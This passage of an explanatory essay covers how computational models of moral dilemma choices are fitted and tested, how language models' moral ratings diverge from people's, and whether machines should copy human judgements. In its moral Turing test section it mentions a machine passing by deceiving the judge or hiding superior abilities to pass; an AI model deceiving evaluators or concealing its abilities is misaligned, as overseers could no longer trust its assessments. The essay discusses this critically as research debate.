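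A is the better choice for predicting which option would win a vote on each dilemma, but a researcher who wants to replace human subjects with simulated answers needs something like B.

### What a good fit leaves open

In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, Roberts and Pashler (2000) argue that a close fit alone should not increase belief in a theory with adjustable parameters. A reader also needs to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether the theory would have fitted any plausible result.

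All three matter for the convoy dilemma. A model with an adjustable penalty for causing deaths can fit any harm threshold a person names, so it is tested only by what it predicts for a second camp of a different size. But if the same person's thresholds vary by hundreds of lives from one day to the next, the data may be too imprecise to count against that prediction. Nearly every theory predicts that people approve less of diverting the trucks as more people die in the first camp, so getting this right is little evidence for any one model.

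Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe objected that good fits had helped to establish successful theories, and gave six examples, including Kepler's. The *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* accepts the three examples from outside psychology as good practice, but for a different reason. It was clear what those theories ruled out, so the data could plausibly have contradicted them.

The worse model can even fit the data better. Wilson and Collins describe a demonstration by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues in which a simulated subject learns which of two options is rewarded, and the good option later becomes the bad one. One model repeats its recent choices. Another repeats a choice that was rewarded and switches after one that was not. The first fits better on every quantitative measure because the learner usually repeats its choices. But it ignores rewards, so in simulations of the task it never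 adapts to the reversal, which was the behaviour the researchers wanted to explain. MoralDM's test had no control dilemmas that could similarly expose a rule of doing nothing.

Wilson and Collins recommend running the fitted model as if it were a subject and checking whether its answers show the same effects as people's. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* treats this as a complement to comparing fits, because a comparison picks the best of the models compared, while a simulation can show that a model does not produce the effect at all.

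### Whether the dilemmas can tell the models apart

Before collecting any data, researchers can generate artificial answers from each model, fit every model to them and count how often the comparison picks the model that generated them. Wilson and Collins call this model recovery. In one of their examples, with five models of a slot-machine game, the comparison picked the most complex model for only 30% of the datasets it had generated. It always picked the simplest model, in which players press buttons at random, for that model's own data, but also for much of the noisy data from the others. If the simplest model were picked in a real experiment, the chance that it had generated the data would be only 54%, assuming the five models were equally likely beforehand. For the most complex model, the chance would be 97%.

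The same exercise shows a weakness in two of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas. The convoy sacrifices 100 people to save 1,000, and the traffic programme sacrifices 50 to save 200. The weakness appears when people who apply a fixed penalty to causing deaths are compared with people who multiply the weight of each death they cause.

| Answers | Fixed penalty | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Act in both | Below 150 lives | Below 4 |
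| Refuse only in the traffic case | 150 to 900 lives | 4 to 10 |
| Refuse in both | Above 900 lives | Above 10 |

Both models allow the same three patterns of answers and rule out the same fourth, so yes-or-no answers to these two dilemmas can't distinguish them, however many subjects take part. A version of the convoy in which one person dies and 100 are saved would help distinguish them. Someone with a penalty of 500 lives would refuse to divert the trucks in that version but divert them in the original, while someone with a multiplier of 20 would divert them in that version but refuse in the original.

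A single model can also fit choices produced by different mechanisms. *Sequential exploration in the Iowa gambling task* notes that very different combinations of parameters sometimes explain the same pattern of choices. Yu and colleagues' harm-aversion parameter had a related problem that required brain scans to resolve.

### The same verdict with different motives

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups of 125 and 742 people had rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales. Wu and Dreher put the same questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b.

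The models' average character ratings correlated with those of the smaller group at 0.90 to 0.95. Each correlation compares only four pairs of averages, one for each thing the doctor might do, so high values are weaker evidence of agreement than they would be with more pairs. Two unrelated sets of four normally distributed numbers correlate at 0.90 or more 5% of the time. Llama's correlation was 0.92 even though it rated the silent doctor and the one who went to the newspaper almost identically, at 4.09 and 4.08.

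People and models differed more in how they rated the doctor's motives. When the doctor reported the fraud, people's ratings of the doctor's wish to help others barely changed (−0.01 points), but their ratings of hostility rose by 0.66. Every model rated the wish to help higher, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, and the models' hostility ratings changed by between −0.38 and +0.49. People who saw hostile motives also tended to rate the doctor's character lower, and this link was reliably weaker in four of the five models. Rescaling the models' ratings would not remove these differences.

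Russo and colleagues found a similar gap in the reasons given for verdicts on forum dilemmas. Language models' ten most common values made up 82% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for people's ten most common values. Autonomy alone made up 22% of the values the models mentioned.

Neither result shows how a model or a person reached the verdict. The motive and character ratings came from the same response, so either could have influenced the other, and Wu and Dreher point out that a model's stated reasons may not reflect what produced its answer. But anyone who claims that models judge the doctor the way people do has to explain why the models describe the doctor differently.

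### Changing one thing at a time

Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that satisfactory fit is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be valid, and recommends testing models under new conditions. In one such test, selective influence, the researcher changes something that should affect only one parameter and checks that the others do not change.

The simplest change to a dilemma is to its numbers, and it works best when the researcher varies the harm and the benefit independently. Yu and colleagues report doing this in a task where people judged someone else's choice to give shocks for money. They made the extra shocks and the extra profit uncorrelated across trials so that they could estimate the effect of each on blame. If large harms always came with large benefits, a model that used only one of them could be mistaken for a model that used both.

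Changing only the causal structure could help resolve the dispute over Waldmann and Dieterich's results. If attention explains them, as they think, support should rise less steeply as more people are threatened when the rescuer pushes the smaller bus than when the rescuer redirects the train. If people instead have an extra aversion to using someone as a means, support should start lower in the pushing story but rise just as steeply on the logistic scale that choice models use. The original experiments compared only one pair of averages, which cannot distinguish a lower starting point from a flatter slope.

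Language models can pass a cruder structural test. *A moral Turing test* (2026) reports that two GPT-3.5 models, as people usually do, endorsed the better outcome more readily in impersonal dilemmas, such as the switch, than in personal ones, such as the footbridge. However, these scenarios are well known and may have been in the models' training data, and the switch and the footbridge differ in more than causal structure.

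One kind of wording test changes the words but not the meaning, so the answers should stay the same. When Oh and Demberg relabelled the Moral Machine options "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of Llama 2 7B's valid answers were "(B)", and almost every apparent moral preference reversed. They traced part of the problem to how Takemoto had generated the dilemmas, which spread the characters unevenly between the labels. If the second option spares the young in 60% of dilemmas, for example, a model that always picks it will seem to favour the young.

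Conversely, when a tiny change in wording alters the meaning, the answers should change. Danica Dillion and colleagues had earlier found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 acts and people's average ratings. Schröder and colleagues reworded 30 of those acts. The table shows some of their results for GPT-4o-mini, with negative numbers for acts rated immoral.

| Change to the act | People, before and after | GPT-4o-mini, before and after |
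|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Closing the lift on an elderly neighbour / mosquito | −2.36 / 1.22 | −3.47 / −3.28 |
| Breaking / taking a wounded fighter's hand to gain information | −2.30 / −1.16 | −3.94 / −2.59 |

In the first two rows, changes that completely altered people's verdicts hardly affected the model's. In the third, the model's verdict moved slightly more than people's did, so it did respond to some changes of wording. People also disagreed more about the rewritten acts, perhaps because some are so strange that their meaning is unclear. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might well take the mosquito into account. But the original correlation did not reveal this problem, because the 464 acts contained no such pairs.

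### Predictions before the data

A model that passes these tests after its designers have seen the results may have passed because they adjusted it. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data, makes such adjustments visible. For example, Cheung and colleagues preregistered their second study of omission bias in language models.

Agrawal and colleagues also predicted where effects would be absent. In their experiment on children who cross illegally, they expected an adult's presence not to matter in eight comparisons, and seven showed no reliable difference. In the experiment on crossings without a signal, all four predicted differences appeared, and no difference appeared in the other four comparisons. A general tendency to penalise certain pedestrians would not produce that pattern, although too small a sample can also make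 a difference seem absent.

These experiments used new participants but the same kind of dilemma that the predictions came from. A harder test would keep the model's weights fixed, including the penalty for swerving, and publish its predictions for a story written by another team, such as Waldmann and Dieterich's train. If the predictions failed, the weights might be wrong, or people might see a train driver's decision differently from a car's. Heck notes that a single experiment cannot show which assumption is wrong, so the researchers would need to change the vehicle, the victims and the controls one at a time.

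## Whether a machine should choose as people do

If a model passed all these tests and correctly predicted how many people in a new sample would refuse to divert the convoy, an aid agency could use it to forecast public reaction to a decision. The agency would still have to decide whether the software that routes its trucks should also refuse.

### The case for matching people

Dehghani and colleagues built MoralDM to model psychological findings, so it made sense to score the program against the majority's choice. But they also write that the more alike two dilemmas are in structure, the more likely an analogy is to give "the correct moral" decision, which treats the common choice as the right one. They do not defend this assumption, but there are two good arguments for it.

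The practical argument is about public acceptance. Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Computational ethics* (2022), point out that AI does little good if people will not use it, and that people use what they trust. A policy that the public rejects wholesale may be unworkable or have harmful side effects. If the agency abandoned a camp it had promised to feed, for example, other camps might start hoarding food. Even someone who judges by outcomes alone should count such harms. However, this argument supports only choices that people will accept from a machine, which may differ from those they would make themselves.

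The other argument is that ethics has little evidence besides people's judgements. Philosophers test their theories against judgements about cases. A theory loses support if it implies that a surgeon should kill one patient for organs that would save five, because nearly everyone thinks the killing is wrong. Awad and colleagues note that normative systems often rest on human intuitions and agree with many widely shared judgements. A designer who overrules people whenever they disagree with a theory loses one of the main ways to discover that the theory is mistaken.

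### The case that many refusals are mistakes

Baron thinks many refusals are errors, because people make similar choices where no moral rule is at stake. People who turn down a vaccine that would lower their own risk aren't protecting a stranger's rights, so their refusal looks like a general mistake about acts and omissions, and Baron suspects the same mistake produces refusals in moral dilemmas. A model that matched people's choices would reproduce the mistake, as would software that used the model to make decisions. If a program left 50 convoys on their routes in cases like Ritov and Baron's, 45,000 more people would die than if it diverted them all.

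The similarity could also have the opposite explanation. People may learn a sound rule against harming others and then misapply it to themselves. In that case, the vaccine decision is the mistake and the moral refusal may be justified. Someone who thinks it wrong to cause 100 deaths may also know that refusing leads to a worse total, and accept it.

Baron's argument is stronger when people's answers conflict with each other. In Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem, a change of wording reverses the majority's choice even though the options stay the same. This reversal is a mistake by almost any moral standard, and a machine that matched both majorities would copy it.

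### Adjusting judgements and principles to each other

Awad and colleagues propose a method between these positions. It adapts reflective equilibrium, in which philosophers compare general principles with judgements about particular cases and revise either until they agree. The computational version has these steps:

1. Researchers write moral principles in a form that a computer can apply, such as logic, equations or code.
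2. They collect judgements about particular cases from representative samples of experts and the public, and summarise them statistically.
3. They apply the principles to test cases, including extreme, real and simulated ones, and measure where the results differ from the judgements.
4. When the two conflict, they modify or abandon one of them after collective reflection.
5. They repeat the process with new cases.

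In kidney allocation, for example, a rule that favours patients in better general health might put low-income patients at a disadvantage, because they tend to have more illnesses. If the researchers found this in data on many patients, they would revise the rule and test it again. A survey that asked people to choose between two patients at a time could easily miss the problem, because it appears only in the overall pattern of decisions.

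In the convoy case, a principle of saving the most lives conflicts with the refusals. Researchers could add a penalty for causing deaths to the principle, or they could discount the refusals if these disappeared once people understood the situation better. The method requires some change but does not determine which, so two teams could end up with different but equally consistent systems. Awad and colleagues recognise that someone has to decide what behaviour is acceptable. Where ethical theory gives no clear answer, they suggest drawing on social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences, and on deliberative democracy.

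They also consider programming machines to follow what the public would believe without ignorance, inattention or bias. To allocate kidneys, researchers would fit weights to people's choices, as Freedman and colleagues did, and then adjust them using evidence of what unbiased participants would choose. This partly answers Baron, since the machine would not have to copy known errors. But researchers would have to decide whether a reluctance to cause harm is a bias, and Baron and his critics disagree about that.

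### The case against a moral Turing test

Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a moral Turing test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine about morality and tries to tell them apart. In another version, the machine passes if the judge finds its answers at least as moral as the person's.

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued against moral Turing tests in 2016. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, make a similar case and report one of Arnold and Scheutz's objections, that the test is insufficient because it leaves out morally significant actions. A machine could discuss famine relief well and still send aid trucks to the wrong place. Arnold and Scheutz also object to using imitation as the standard, because a machine could pass by deceiving the judge or by reasoning badly in a human way, and a machine capable of acting better than people might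 have to hide that to pass. They prefer verification, in which designers build a transparent decision process and establish in advance how it will behave. An aid agency, for instance, would have to know which numbers and circumstances make its software divert a convoy before letting the software control one.

*The Moral Turing Test* (2024) defends the test as a sufficiency test, meaning that passing is good evidence that a machine acts morally, but failing is not evidence that it doesn't. This answers the worry about machines that are better than people, since they could fail without being judged immoral. The worry about deception remains, because a sufficiency test must not let a deceptive machine pass. The test would also need varied dilemmas, so that a program that always did nothing could not pass.

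Verification can establish that the software follows its rule about convoys, but the agency still has to choose the rule.

### What people do when the harm is real

A designer who wants a machine to choose as people do must also decide whether it should match what people say they would do or what they actually do. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared the two. In the experiment, 192 students entered a laboratory one at a time and saw two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter told each student that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

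In the laboratory, 16% of students let the shock go to the five mice, compared with 34% of those who only imagined the choice (p = .017). All the students had earlier rated their approval of the sacrificial options in ten trolley-style dilemmas on a five-point scale. Among those who imagined the choice, each extra point of approval went with roughly double the odds of pressing the button (odds ratio 2.14). In the laboratory, the ratings did not reliably predict who pressed it (odds ratio 1.35, p = .41), but students who had approved more of sacrifice reported less doubt and discomfort about their decision.

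Evans and Brandt (2019) tested whether the ratings predicted imagined choices better than laboratory choices, and found no reliable difference. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept that the sample was too small for this comparison. They add that the laboratory group was large enough for a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one in the imagined version. The experiment is therefore evidence against a strong link between the ratings and real choices, but doesn't rule out a weaker one.

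It is also unclear how real the laboratory choice seemed to participants. On average, they said they had been 55% sure that no shock would follow. Bostyn and colleagues found that accounting for this scepticism did not change their results, but many students may have thought they were only risking harm to a mouse.

In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford cite an earlier experiment of theirs that had the opposite result. Participants could click a switch so that one child in a Ugandan orphanage, instead of five others, lost a meal.

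| Experiment | Would redirect the harm, if imagined | Redirected the harm in the real version |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks to mice | 66% | 84% |
| Meals, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Meals, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

Bostyn and Roets suggest that the type of harm might explain the difference. The mice were in the room and faced pain, while the children were on another continent and stood to lose meals they would not have had without the experiment. Whatever the explanation, a designer can't correct questionnaire answers by assuming that people always act for the greater good more, or less, than they say they would.

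Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues later had 794 participants choose whether to let two people receive real, painful electric shocks or have a third person receive one instead (*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 2025). Participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately" predicted these choices, although Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

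After watching the first shocks, participants faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn adds that the first decision gave no information about the second. This is compatible with two-thirds of participants repeating their choice. If one option drew about 79% of the choices in each round, independent choices would match about two-thirds of the time.

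In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) found that hypothetical answers can predict choices years later. He recruited 301 people who had answered trolley questions four to five years earlier and put other participants' one-dollar bonuses on the tracks. People who had always chosen the smaller loss of life were 13 percentage points more likely than others to always choose the smaller loss of money. When both tracks held bonuses, so that saving some meant destroying others, the difference was only 7 points and less reliable. About 87% of participants always chose the smaller loss in these cases. The low stakes may have made that easier, so the result is weak evidence of how many would sacrifice a life.

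Stated judgements can still be useful to a designer. Bostyn and Roets cite an argument by Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) that hypothetical answers matter because few people ever face such a dilemma but many judge those who do. The public would judge the agency's software in the same way. Designers also decide in advance, without a 20-second timer, so their situation may be closer to answering a questionnaire than to standing in front of the mice.

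### Whether refusals survive reflection

Baron and his critics could agree on much of this if they knew which refusals people would still endorse after careful thought. The evidence is mixed. Baron and Leshner's students kept most of their absolute values even when they could think of counterexamples, but Waldmann and Dieterich's pilot subjects stopped distinguishing moving the threat from moving the victim once they saw both versions. Some commitments may therefore survive a challenge, while others may last only until people compare cases.

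Dickinson's participants had also taken a cognitive reflection test, which measures how well people resist a tempting but wrong answer. With each extra point on its six-point scale, they were about 3 percentage points more likely to always choose the smaller loss of money. But in their earlier answers about lives, higher scorers were less likely to always choose the smaller loss. So reflective people do not consistently favour the better total. The test also measures a lasting trait, so it cannot show what would happen if the same person thought for longer.

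A more direct experiment would ask people about the convoy, give them the best arguments on both sides, and ask again a week later in different words. If most refusals disappeared, the case for copying them would be much weaker. If most persisted, Baron could still argue that people had only become better at defending an error, and he and Goodwin have found signs of such rationalisation. But he would then need an argument for his standard that did not depend on people coming to accept it.

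### Whose answers count

Experts and the public sometimes disagree about what a machine should do. A German commission ruled in 2016–17 that self-driving cars must not choose between victims by age, although surveys find that people would usually spare the young. Awad and colleagues describe similar disagreements over COVID-19 vaccines and ventilators. Some disagreements might shrink if the public were better informed. Most people do not know, for example, how painful kidney dialysis is or how long a patient can live on it. If a disagreement persists among well-informed people, it is probably about values, and more surveys will not settle it.

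Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) criticise systems such as Delphi in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. Collected judgements record what certain people think, but users may take the answers of a program trained on them as rulings on what is right. The best reply is that such a model can be a starting point. Awad and colleagues suggest that designers could model human judgement and then correct the model to meet normative standards, which might work better than starting without human data. This reply holds only if designers make the corrections and can justify them.

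Averaging people's preferences can also disadvantage minorities. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton study the method of averaging fitted weights that Noothigattu and colleagues applied to the Moral Machine data. They consider a majority and a minority group, with no disagreement within either. Even if everyone answers honestly, the minority wins less than its proportional share of the disputed cases, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more.

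A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Treat each group's weights as an arrow of the same length, with an angle θ between the two arrows, and let α be the minority's share of the population. If the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, the minority wins a fraction φ/θ of the disputed cases, where

tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ).

For a minority of 30%, this gives:

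| Share of cases in which the groups disagree | Share of those cases won by the minority |
|---|---|
| 33% | 28% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 83% | 13% |

Averaging would still do better than an ordinary majority vote, in which this minority would lose every disputed case. Picking one person at random to decide each case would let the minority win 30% of disputed cases on average, but it could treat two identical patients differently. Another option is to set some rules that no majority can override, as the German commission did with age. That protects old people from being outvoted, but somebody still has to decide what to protect.

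How the decision affects the people surveyed also matters. The refugees in the two camps have more at stake than the students who answer questions about them, yet even a large, representative survey could include no refugees. Comparing the answers of people who have depended on food aid with those of people who have not would show whether leaving out the first group changes the result.

### Whether a machine is in a bystander's position

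A bystander at the trolley tracks faces one emergency, whereas an aid agency's software applies a rule that its designers chose in advance, perhaps to hundreds of deliveries, so the distinction between acting and not acting can disappear. Suppose the software is planning next month's deliveries and can supply only one of two camps. If it supplies the first, 1,000 people will die in the second, and if it supplies the second, 100 will die in the first. No trucks are on the road yet, so neither plan counts as doing nothing.

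Researchers could give people both the planning version and the original dilemma. If people chose the second camp when planning but refused to divert trucks already on their way, they would be objecting to interrupting a delivery. Developers would then have no reason to build that refusal into software that plans routes from scratch.

People's reasons for their choices also bear on whether a machine should choose as they do. One of Bostyn's participants left the shocks as they were because "I did not want to be responsible for who was the victim." A designer cannot avoid responsibility this way, since writing a rule that leaves the trucks alone is also a decision. Other reasons apply more strongly to software. Many participants who faced the choice a second time considered who had already suffered, and a program that keeps records could do the same. A model trained only on isolated dilemmas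 would not learn to consider past suffering.

A machine's role can also create obligations that a bystander does not have. If the agency has promised food to the first camp, the case for keeping the trucks on their route may be stronger for its software than for a passer-by. Camps may also plan around a predictable rule, so the agency should compare the effects of whole policies as well as the deaths in a single case. Simulations could estimate some of these effects, but only under assumptions about how camps and donors would respond.

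Delegating the choice can also change how people behave. Awad and colleagues suggest that a judge who uses a machine's advice on bail might be tempted to blame the machine for a controversial decision, and that relying too much on such systems could weaken people's own moral reasoning. They also cite Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, who want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Awad and colleagues answer that a shortage of human carers will lead hospitals and nursing homes to use more robots, which will face moral trade-offs whether or not they are designed to reason about ethics. That is a good argument for preparing these robots for trade-offs, but a robot could also hand the hardest ones to a person when there is time.
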